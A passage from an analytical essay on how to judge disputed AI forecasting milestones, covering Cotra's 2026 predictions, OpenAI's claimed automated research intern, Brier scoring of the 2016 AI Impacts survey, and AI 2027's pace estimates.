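| Game play | play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | met | match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | not met |
| Logistics | organise a child's birthday party | unclear | organise a wedding for 100 guests | far from met |
| Video | make a coherent four-minute video | not yet, but close | make a short film that could pass for a festival entry | not yet |
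| Game design | make a simple two-hour visual novel | probably met | make a game as good as an admired one | not met |
| Mathematics | solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | met | write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | ambiguous |

The deadline is 31 December, so a "not met" verdict in August is provisional. The Olympiad verdict was easy after several companies announced perfect scores, but most of the other verdicts required some judgement.

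The Pokémon forecast ruled out special fine-tuning and allowed only a generic harness, with no more help than in an earlier experiment, Claude Plays Pokémon. In May, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps and several months of play. In June, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from what a typical ten-year-old would need.

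She also compared computing effort. She estimated that a child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, and that a leading model performs about 4 × 10¹¹ per token (a word or piece of a word). She concluded from this that Claude seems significantly more efficient at learning the game.

Her figures put the child's computation at 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations in 50 hours, enough for Fable to process 450 million tokens. Fable would therefore use less computation than the child if it processed fewer than 2,500 tokens a second over the same period. A model usually writes far more slowly than that, but it also has to read each new game state and perhaps its earlier notes, so the answer depends partly on how one counts the reading. It depends even more on the estimate of the brain's computation. If that estimate is a hundred times too high, Fable's limit falls to 25 tokens a second.

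Cotra did not mention computing effort in her January forecast. For unclear cases, she had imagined a budget similar to what a person would charge for the task, which is hard to apply to a child playing a game. In August she explained that she is interested in game play because it shows how well an agent learns during a task. If that is the point of the milestone, a judge should also ask what Fable knew beforehand. Cotra assumed in her Slay the Spire forecast that the AI had not trained on guides to the game, but she made no such assumption for Pokémon, and Pokémon walkthroughs are widely available online. She also does not describe Fable's harness. If it was generic enough, the result meets the milestone as written, but it is weaker evidence that Fable learned the game by playing it, since Fable may have trained on walkthroughs.

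Slay the Spire is a card game in which players build a deck as they climb a tower. Cotra chose the second edition for her forecast because there was probably more about the first for a model to memorise. Epoch AI's agents have beaten the first edition, though as she understands it their score is far below the top human level. The agent in a project called Agentic STS won six of ten runs at the game's basic difficulty and none of 21 at a harder setting. It seems to use a harness built for the game, which should help, but it probably had less practice than her forecast allowed. Cotra guessed that more practice would not have been enough, and judged the milestone not met.

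The target also changed. In January it was the win rate of "a top player", but in the August post it was the win rate of a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours". The later target is easier to reach, since top players usually have much more practice. The change did not affect the verdict, but it could have if an agent had played as well as a talented beginner.

### What silence about a task means

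Organising the birthday party involves finding a date, sending invitations, tracking replies, and ordering food and decorations within a budget. Cotra thought agents could do each part, but she had not seen one do the whole job. She asked two AI models whether it had been done. Fable's answer was that it probably had, but undocumented, and the answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was that it probably hadn't. She leaned towards Sol's view, then settled on "unclear", because an agent might manage it with more setup and expense than a party is worth.

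How much the lack of a documented case matters depends on how likely one would be if agents had the ability. Suppose a judge starts with a 60% probability that agents can organise the party, and thinks that, if they can, there was a 30% chance of a documented case by August. Finding none lowers the probability to

(0.60 × 0.70) / (0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40) ≈ 0.51.

The wedding is different because companies could make money from it, and Cotra was confident she would have heard about the first one. If the judge again starts at 60% but expects a 90% chance of a documented case if the milestone was met, finding none lowers the probability to 13%.

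For the party, running the test would be easier than arguing about what the lack of reported attempts means. A few parents could give an agent a budget and a guest list. Cotra's January rule about costs would also settle part of her doubt, because it rules out an agent that needs much more money than a human organiser.

### The mathematics paper "beaten in spirit"

The harder mathematics forecast was that AI could, "from scratch", write a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them. Cotra first assumed this met the milestone, but when she said so on X, several people replied that agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper themselves. She then called the forecast ambiguous,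 but said it felt "beaten in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

The January forecast says "write a paper", so the people who objected were not adding a requirement. An answer to an open question also may not be interesting enough for a top journal. Read literally, the forecast was not shown to have come true by August, and Cotra herself thought agents' poor writing might keep it from coming true by December.

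Her account of what she meant is still credible. She gave the task only a 20% chance, so a lenient verdict counts against her forecast. This doesn't fully rule out bias, because she also argues that AI may soon advance very quickly and that people are unprepared, and a year of fast progress supports that argument. Separating the mathematics from the writing in January would have helped. The survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* has separate tasks for proving publishable theorems, which respondents expected to take 22 years, and for researching and writing a machine learning paper, which they expected to take 19.

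A forecaster can also avoid the word "could". *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* discusses a forecast that a major machine learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an AI scientist. The forecast came true when a workshop at ICLR, one such conference, accepted a paper from a system called AI Scientist-v2. A workshop is a much lower bar than a top mathematics journal, but judging this forecast didn't require guessing what reviewers would have said.

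### AI models as assistant judges

Cotra delegated much of the scoring to Fable and Sol but made the final decisions herself, which mattered for the video forecast. Fable's first assessment was that AI had already made a coherent four-minute video, and several start-ups seemed to offer this. But when Cotra asked the models for the best specific examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

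For the visual novel, both models cited games on the online shop Steam that their sellers advertise as made almost entirely with AI. Cotra suspected that most of these games took much more human guidance than the single paragraph of instructions specified in her forecast. She still thought a good harness could probably produce a game that met her strict criteria, so her verdict relies more on her own estimate than on the Steam games.

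Two models agreeing is weaker evidence than two independent judges agreeing, because the models may both have relied on the same advertisements. Fable also helped score forecasts that covered its own Pokémon game. This is a conflict of interest, although nothing suggests that it affected the verdict.

In January, Cotra planned to rely on friends who understand AI capabilities when a task was too expensive to test. She did not name them or say what would happen if they disagreed. In her view, two of her ten milestones had clearly been met by August. If the visual novel, the party and the mathematics paper also count, the total is five, the number her probabilities implied for the whole year.

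### Ways to decide a disputed milestone

People who have to resolve a question like the mathematics paper can choose from several rules, each of which is open to abuse.

| Rule | What it protects against | How someone can abuse it | Verdict on the mathematics paper in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal reading | a judge who rewrites the question | meeting the words with a trivial case, or rejecting a result over a trivial departure | not shown to be met |
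| Reading by intent | a verdict that depends on careless wording | remembering a convenient intention | met, if Cotra was thinking only of the mathematics |
| Named judge | an endless argument | choosing a sympathetic judge, or lobbying one | whatever the judge decides |
| Panel | one person's bias or mistake | filling the panel with allies | depends on the majority |
| Split verdict | treating a near miss like a complete failure | making vague forecasts that always earn half credit | half met |
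| Voiding the question | a verdict based on a guess | voiding only the questions one would have lost | none |

Reading by intent is the easiest to stretch after a near miss. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* jokes that a forecast of declining investment in robots was "spiritually" right because investment only doubled, from $1.4 billion to $3 billion, but it counts the forecast as wrong.

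The same thing can happen less openly. Suppose a system translates 88 of the forecaster's 100 radio reports acceptably, two short of her pass mark, and she discovers that two of the failures came from damaged recordings. She may be right to object to those two. But if she checks only the failures, the score can only rise, even though some of the 88 successes may have come from reports that were too short or too easy.

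A sceptic can do the reverse. If a later system passes 93 reports, he might object that too many came from a quiet studio, even though he accepted the same recordings when systems were failing. A useful check is to ask whether the person would have objected if the result had gone the other way. Better still, both sides can agree before anyone sees the score that they will examine successes as well as failures.

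A named judge settles the dispute, as Gwern could have done in the image bet, but the judge should have nothing to gain from the result. Eli Lifland, who resolved the questions in AI Digest's 2025 survey, also took part in it. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard because he was in charge of the resolutions and the scoring method. Anonymity removes the temptation to improve his public rank, but he may still want his forecasts to be right. A panel can reduce this problem, but only if both sides help choose its members.

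*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* scores each prediction in an earlier scenario 0 if it was clearly wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was clearly right. Ten near misses therefore get the same total as five clear successes and five clear failures, so a forecaster can do quite well by being vague. The review also rates each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5, which at least distinguishes a bold near miss from an easy one.

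For the mathematics paper, a judge could publish the literal and intended verdicts separately, because readers who care about the theorems need a different answer from readers who care about the paper. If a bet or score requires a single verdict, the literal one is safer, since the wording was written before the results.

### OpenAI's research intern

Some milestones depend on a test that nobody will run. Cotra gave a 10% probability to near-full automation of AI research by the end of 2026. She defined this as the point at which the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. No company is likely to try this. In August she used a different threshold, which she calls parity, at which the company would be better off firing those people than giving up its AI agents. She acknowledged the change and thought both thresholds would be reached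 at about the same time. For either threshold, a judge has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how much work companies give their agents.

OpenAI used evidence of this kind to judge a more modest goal of its own. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an internal goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026, "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs". The Information described the goal as AI systems that could do AI research at the level of an intern. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* added that OpenAI meant the system to speed up human research significantly. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days.

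On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It used "research intern" to mean a human-directed system that can do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

| Description of the intern | When it appeared | What OpenAI reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
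| runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs | October 2025 | no number of GPUs |
| significantly speeds up research | October 2025 | more code and experiments, and a common impression among staff that research is faster |
| autonomous | March 2026 | people intervened in over half of successful tasks of four to eight hours |
| handles tasks that take a few days | March 2026 | success rates generally rose from January to July |
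| works on well-defined tasks under human direction | September 2026 | people set priorities, and agents do very little high-level planning |

In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This is OpenAI's most widely reported number, but it is less relevant than it looks because it measures running time, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of research output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully interprets it as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace.

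The intervention rate is more informative. Suppose that half of successful six-hour tasks need no help, and that people step in at a steady rate. A task that takes three eight-hour days contains four six-hour stretches, so only about one in 16 would need no help. The real figure could be higher or lower because long tasks may differ from short ones, and OpenAI's text gives no intervention rate for tasks of several days. It also doesn't distinguish between answering a quick question and rescuing a failed experiment.

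OpenAI has a reasonable case for its claim. Human interns also need supervision, and most ask for help more than once a day. They rarely plan a laboratory's research either, so the agents' limited planning is not a serious objection. The yardstick of a few days had been public for six months, so OpenAI did not invent it to suit the result. OpenAI also published the intervention rate, even though the rate weakens its claim.

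The first objection is that OpenAI, as Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes, set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. If OpenAI had called the intern "autonomous", then "under human direction" is a looser target. The definition also doesn't specify a success rate, so a system that "can carry out" tasks lasting several days might succeed at nine in ten of them or one in ten.

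An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of the success rates. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, leaving those tasks out makes the agents look better than they are.

OpenAI's claim is plausible under its September definition, but the figures in its text do not establish it, and they count against a strict reading of "autonomous". The October 2025 goal is too vague to resolve, partly because nobody can tell whether the GPUs were a requirement or only a description of OpenAI's plans.

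A better test would be fairly simple. OpenAI could collect 50 projects that human interns had completed, give them to its agents with the same amount of supervision, and ask outside researchers to grade both sets of work without knowing which set came from the agents. OpenAI would have to choose projects whose results the agents had not already seen.

### A procedure for judging a substitute result

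1. Write down the specified conditions, then list every way in which the actual test differed. Mark a condition as unknown if the report doesn't mention it.
2. Decide whether each difference made the test easier or harder. A pass on a stricter test settles the milestone, and a failure on an easier one rules out that system.
3. Check that one system met all the conditions by the deadline.
4. If the result is still open, look for systems that have taken both tests, or run the specified test. A small trial is often cheaper than a long dispute.
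5. If neither is possible, estimate the probability that the milestone was met, using a threshold agreed in advance. Leave it unresolved if the probability falls short in both directions.
6. Ask whether the same reasoning would have been acceptable if the result had gone the other way, then publish the reasons with the verdict.

The original report is worth reading at the first step. Kahn wrote that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems, but according to OpenAI's own post, several teams had seen attendance at their office hours fall and one had stopped holding them.

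### Clauses for a new forecast

Forecasters can prevent many of these disputes by addressing the problems they foresee. Cotra also forecast that the longest time horizon METR reported in 2026 would be 24 hours. She knew that METR would need new tasks to measure this accurately, and that these would change the mix of tasks, but wrote that she was "not thinking too hard about that". She could have settled the matter by adding a sentence on whether results from the new tasks would count.

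The translation forecaster could add clauses like these.

| Question | Possible clause |
|---|---|
| Is ability enough? | A system must have produced the translations by the deadline. An expert's opinion that one could do so does not count. |
| What if somebody revises the test? | The original 100 recordings count. If they are no longer available, the judge chooses 100 similar reports before seeing any system's translations. |
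| What evidence suffices? | The tester must publish the recordings, all the translations, both translators' decisions and the number of attempts. |
| Who decides? | A named judge with no stake in the result decides within 30 days. A named substitute takes over if the judge is unavailable. |
| What if nobody runs the test? | The question resolves as No, because it asks what a system has done. |
| What if the evidence is still unclear? | The judge voids the question unless one verdict is at least 95% likely. |

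The clause covering what happens if nobody runs the test should be consistent with the clause about ability. If the forecaster wanted to predict what AI could do, resolving the question as No would penalize her because other people weren't interested in running the test. She could ask the judge to test two leading systems soon after the deadline, using versions that existed before it, and to void the question if that is impossible.

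Anyone who writes a forecast about OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, should also choose now between two descriptions of it. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI follow human intentions. Kahn describes one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. A system might meet the first description without meeting the second.

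## How disputed verdicts change a forecaster's score

Better clauses can't help with forecasts that have already been made. Scoring a set of those forecasts requires a verdict on each disputed milestone. A questionable verdict may change the score noticeably or not at all, depending on the probability the forecaster stated.

### Scoring the 2016 survey

Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the forecasts for 32 tasks in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, including the StarCraft, quicksort and transcription milestones. Respondents had estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and Levermore used the median answers.

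He wrote in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Because "feasible" allowed a laboratory up to a year to do the work, he used the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey and checked whether any AI had publicly done each task by a year later. This misses tasks that laboratories could have done but never tried, or did in secret, so he thinks his count is probably too low.

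He also had to turn each task's three dates into one probability, so he rounded down. The experts gave StarCraft a 10% chance within two years, 50% within five and 90% within ten, so at five and a half years it counts as 50%. For good Python code, the dates were three, ten and twenty years, so it counts as 10%. Four tasks had less than a 10% chance at that point, and he says he rounded those up to 10%.

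| Probability | Tasks | Met | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |

The total is 6.80. Dividing by 32 gives a Brier score of 0.2125, which he reports as 0.21. He judged that 10 tasks had been met, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that the experts had expected about nine. He concluded that they had done "a fairly good job".

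### The effect of reversing one verdict

A forecast with probability p adds (1 − p)² to the total if the milestone was met and p² if it was not. Changing the verdict from "not met" to "met" therefore changes the total by

(1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p,

and the average over n forecasts by (1 − 2p)/n.

With 32 tasks, that is an increase of 0.025 for a task at 10%, no change for a task at 50%, and a decrease of 0.025 for a task at 90%. Lenient verdicts therefore worsen the scores of forecasters who thought the milestones unlikely, and strict verdicts improve them. The effect is larger when there are fewer forecasts. With eight, one reversal at 10% moves the score by 0.1.

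Scott Alexander, who made the bet on image generators, had been working on a similar review and disputed several of the verdicts. Levermore then changed two of them. He changed StarCraft from met to not met, which didn't affect the score because the experts had given it a 50% chance. He also changed "concisely explain its game play" from not met to met, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21 because the experts had given it a 10% chance. The number of tasks met stayed at ten.

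The evidence for the second change was weak. The milestone covers any computer game that a machine can play well. His evidence was that ChatGPT had explained its own Scrabble moves and had clearly described what an Atari program might be doing. ChatGPT had not watched the program play, so a literal judge would probably say that nobody had shown the milestone was met.

The high-school essay is a closer case. At first he found no essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had received high marks, and one teacher had given two of its history essays 9 out of 20 or lower. A reader then pointed him to a result from Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he agreed was good enough. He did not change the verdict because, by his account, Bing's AI had come out after his cut-off, but he calculated that accepting the Bing result would raise the score to 0.24. The formula gives 0.2125 + 0.025 = 0.2375, which rounds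 to the same figure.

Readers also disputed four other tasks.

| Task | Probability | Published verdict | Effect of reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 50% | not met | none |
| Sort very long lists | 50% | met | none |
| Explain its game play | 10% | met | −0.025 |
| Transcribe as well as a typical human | 10% | met | −0.025 |
| Write good Python code for quicksort | 10% | met | −0.025 |
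| Translate as well as a bilingual human | 10% | not met | +0.025 |
| Write a high-school essay that gets high marks | 10% | not met | +0.025 |

The StarCraft verdict does not affect the score, although readers argued about it at some length. The dispute over what "given only" means in the Python task changes the score by 0.025. The translation verdict matters as much as the Python one, though it received less attention than StarCraft. Both tests of translation were weak. Alexander counted the milestone as met after a few quick tests of ChatGPT, whereas Levermore had asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they were better than AI at translating web pages.

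Reversing the verdicts on both transcription and Python lowers the score to 0.16. A strict judge who rejected all seven tasks would count six milestones as met and give the experts a score of 0.14. A lenient judge who accepted all seven would count 13 and give them 0.26. The strict judge would credit AI with less progress but rate the forecasts as more accurate, because the experts had given most of these seven tasks only a 10% chance.

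The score depends on which milestones were met as well as how many. If 15 tasks had been met, the top of the published interval, the score could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.34. It would be 0.24 if four of the five additional tasks had a probability of 50%, and 0.34 if all five had a probability of 10%.

This also limits how much the tasks that nobody tried can affect the score. He guessed that if the top laboratories had tried a year earlier, they would have had a 40 to 50% chance of managing two of these four: Angry Birds, Atari games after 20 minutes of training, folding laundry, and Go with limited practice. The experts had given each of the first three a 50% chance, so only the Go verdict could have changed the score.

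### How much the rounding matters

Levermore thought that rounding down penalised the experts unfairly. One way to check is to draw a straight line between the probabilities at the dates they gave. They gave the essay a 10% chance within two years and 50% within seven, which makes it 38% at five and a half years. Doing this for all 32 tasks, with a line from zero for the four tasks below 10%, gives a score of 0.216, almost the same as before. The experts' score improves on some tasks but worsens on others, especially Angry Birds, where their probability rises from 50% to 80% and the milestone was not met.

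The disputes affect the score less with these probabilities, because the forecasts for several of the contested tasks are closer to 50%. Accepting the essay adds 0.0075 to the score instead of 0.025, and the range between the strict and the lenient judge narrows from 0.14–0.26 to 0.16–0.23. But Angry Birds now matters, because the experts' score would improve by about 0.02 if a judge thought it had been feasible all along.

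The way the survey asked its questions also affected the probabilities. When the survey asked how long it would take for an AI song to have a 50% chance of reaching the top forty, respondents said ten years. When it asked for the probability within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. In a sample of ten tasks, asking for the probability gave a lower estimate in five, made no difference in three and gave a higher estimate in two.

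### Whether the experts did fairly well

Saying 50% to everything would have given a Brier score of 0.25, so 0.21 is only slightly better. Levermore also shifted all the experts' dates later or earlier and scored the results, which ranged from 0.24 to 0.29. He inferred that the experts had been about right on the pace of progress.

The lenient judge's 0.26 isn't comparable with those published figures unless the shifted forecasts are scored against the same verdicts. The next table rescores all of them from his table of dates, with probabilities below 10% rounded up to 10%. The last row is an invented forecaster who, like the experts, expected nine of the 32 tasks to be met, but had no idea which, so gave each one 28%.

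| Forecasts | Published score | Rescored, his verdicts | All seven disputed tasks rejected | All seven accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.243 | 0.143 | 0.318 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.233 | 0.133 | 0.308 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 | 0.213 | 0.138 | 0.263 |
| 1.2 times earlier | 0.24 | 0.230 | 0.155 | 0.280 |
| 1.5 times earlier | 0.29 | 0.253 | 0.178 | 0.253 |
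| 28% for every task | none | 0.216 | 0.161 | 0.257 |

The rescored figures for the shifted forecasts are lower than the published ones. For the later dates, this seems to be because he treated probabilities below 10% as zero. Doing the same reproduces his 0.27 and 0.25 exactly, though his summary gives 0.26 for the first. It is unclear why the figures for the earlier dates differ.

With his verdicts, the experts' own dates score best. With the strict judge's verdicts, dates 1.2 times later score slightly better, and with the lenient judge's, dates 1.5 times earlier do. The margins are small, and the lenient result depends on the rescoring, because the experts' own dates would stay ahead with the published 0.29. Still, whether the experts were slightly too optimistic or slightly too pessimistic about AI depends on seven arguable verdicts.

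The invented forecaster, who gives every task 28%, is a bigger problem for the claim that the experts did well. On the published verdicts this forecaster scores 0.216, so the experts' knowledge of which tasks would come first improved their score by only about 0.003. The experts did better by a wider margin than Levermore's random assignment of their forecasts to the tasks, which scored 0.31, but that was one unlucky shuffle. The average over all possible shuffles is 0.27, and about 11% of them score at least as well as the experts did.

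The experts expected about nine milestones to be met, and between six and 13 were, depending on the disputed verdicts. That is respectable for a forecast more than five years ahead, but there is much less evidence that the experts knew which areas of AI would advance fastest. Luck also has a large effect on a score based on only 32 tasks. If these were a random sample of independent tasks, the standard error of the score would be about 0.05, nearly as large as the amount the disputed verdicts could move it in either direction.

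### Milestones forecast after they were met

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2022, and Alexander thought its answers cast doubt on the 2016 group's success. Respondents still put several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT achieved a few months later and at least one that he thought had clearly been met before the survey came out. He suspected that the 2016 group had only been lucky.

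After only a quick look at the new data, Levermore agreed that many of the tasks he had marked as met still had median dates in the future. He said this counts against the experts only if his verdicts are right. Some answers had moved in a sensible direction, with the median date for answering open-ended questions well falling from ten years away to about three.

Respondents may not have known what the latest systems could do, or they may have read the wording more strictly than he did. Someone who took "answer open-ended questions well" to mean answering reliably, on any subject and without inventing facts, could have known every system of 2022 and still said three years. Asking how many years a task will take may also have contributed, because it suggests that nobody has done the task yet.

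If the 2022 respondents were badly informed, their answers are weak evidence of what the 2016 forecasters meant. If experts generally read the milestones strictly, a judge who wants to follow the forecasters' intent should reject more of the ten successes, which would improve the 2016 score towards 0.14. A survey could distinguish these explanations by describing a particular system's results and asking respondents whether the milestone had been met. A respondent who says yes, but had forecast that the milestone was three years away, was badly informed.

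### The pace of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project instead scored its AI 2027 scenario by pace. In February 2026 it estimated that quantitative measures of progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Scoring this way keeps a near miss from counting as a complete failure, but it adds a new source of dispute.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and $500 billion in October. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June. The increase took about two months in the scenario and about six in reality, so on those dates alone the real pace would be about a third of the scenario's.

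For a quantity measured at a fixed date, a simple version of the calculation is

pace = (actual value − starting value) / (forecast value − starting value).

The starting value appears twice, and it may be an estimate. For example, nobody can directly observe one of the scenario's quantities, AI software R&D uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software research. After publishing the scenario, its authors lowered their estimate of what the uplift had been in early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of 2025 was similar to their old one for the start of the year.

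Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecasters in a scenario start with an uplift of 1.3 and predict 1.5 a year later. After the year, they decide that the uplift actually started at 1.1 and is now 1.3.

| Calculation | Actual gain | Forecast gain | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old starting value | 1.3 − 1.3 = 0 | 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2 | 0% |
| Use the new starting value, keep the forecast of 1.5 | 1.3 − 1.1 = 0.2 | 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4 | 50% |
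| Use the new starting value and the gain originally forecast | 1.3 − 1.1 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% |

The last calculation measures whether uplift grew as fast as expected, while the first measures how far reality had moved beyond the scenario's starting point. The AI 2027 team compared their new estimate of uplift with the old starting value and got a pace of only 17%. One member later objected to reading this as a rate, because he thought uplift had grown about as fast as expected but from a lower level. His correction is fair, but a lower level still means that reality is behind the scenario.

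A forecaster's score can also depend on which version of the forecast is judged. METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task at which an AI model succeeds four times out of five, moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' original model. It moved at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph they had shared, which contained an error. The same measurements therefore put the forecast slightly behind reality if the original model is judged, and well ahead of it if the graph is judged. The 0.66 figure is the better test of what the forecasters told the public, because readers in April 2025 saw the graph, while the 1.04 figure is the better test of their forecasting model.

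The score also depends on how the measures are combined. The 65% comes from averaging over categories, which gives between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of those 15 are about computing power, and the authors did not want it to dominate because they consider it less central to tracking AI progress. That is sensible, but someone who thinks computing power drives progress could defend the higher figure.

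In a later update, in August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70 to 90%, which one author summarized as about 75%. The project had changed which predictions it counted, so the increase of ten percentage points doesn't mean that progress had sped up by that much. It had removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, one of which was for SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been surprisingly slow. It had also split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal systems. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but not for judging how well the forecasters did in 2025.

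The difference matters because the forecasters use the pace to adjust their timelines. The Automated Coder is an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The forecasters expect it in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%, but would expect it in early 2028 at 60%.

### Reporting a range

When several verdicts are disputed, a reviewer should publish the score under the literal reading and the lowest and highest scores that defensible verdicts would give. The reviewer should also list the disputed milestones and how reversing each verdict would change the score. For the 2016 survey, this would show readers that the StarCraft dispute doesn't matter to the score and that the translation verdict would benefit from a better test than a few web pages.

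The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Its hit rate is 48% if partials get no credit and 57% if they get half credit. The gap is much wider for the ten graded forecasts from 2025, which were two hits, five partials and three misses. Their hit rate is 20% with no credit for partials, 45% with half credit and 70% with full credit.

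Half credit for a disputed milestone works for a hit rate but not for a Brier score. If a judge records the milestone as 0.5, a forecaster who said 10% gets a penalty of (0.10 − 0.5)² = 0.16. Her penalty would be 0.81 if the judge ruled the milestone met and 0.01 if not, which average 0.41. A judge who considers the two verdicts equally likely should use 0.41, because 0.16 understates her expected penalty.

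Scores for numerical forecasts also need a range. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the best OSWorld score in the AI Digest survey was 60%. When the recorded result changed from 66.3% to 72.6%, the same forecast's error doubled from 6.3 to 12.6 points.

Reporting a score as a range could let forecasters escape blame. AI 2027 could quote 84% to admirers and 58% to critics, and a forecaster with a bad record could dispute enough verdicts to make the range include a good score. The danger is greater when forecasters grade themselves, as both AI 2027 and the State of AI Report do.

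A forecaster who reports a single score can still pick the most convenient verdict on each disputed milestone and publish a flattering result without disclosing the disputes. A range shows how much the score depends on those verdicts. It can also show that a forecast was wrong however the dispute is settled, as with AI 2027's SWE-bench forecast, which was wrong from every starting score that people have proposed.

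The range should include only verdicts that someone can support from the specification or the evidence, and the reviewer should settle the list before calculating any scores. Applying one strict and one lenient reading to every milestone is also better than choosing the most helpful verdict for each. The reviewer must score competing forecasters against the same two sets of verdicts. If one forecaster scores better under both, the disputes don't affect who won.

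Reviewers can also state what would change their verdicts. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts and lists the conditions under which its author would change those grades. The State of AI Report publishes a one-line justification for each verdict, never edits a prediction's original wording, and includes a warning to treat its partial grades with suspicion. A forecaster who claims that a milestone was nearly met would find it harder to use the same excuse next year if she had already written down what would count as a miss.
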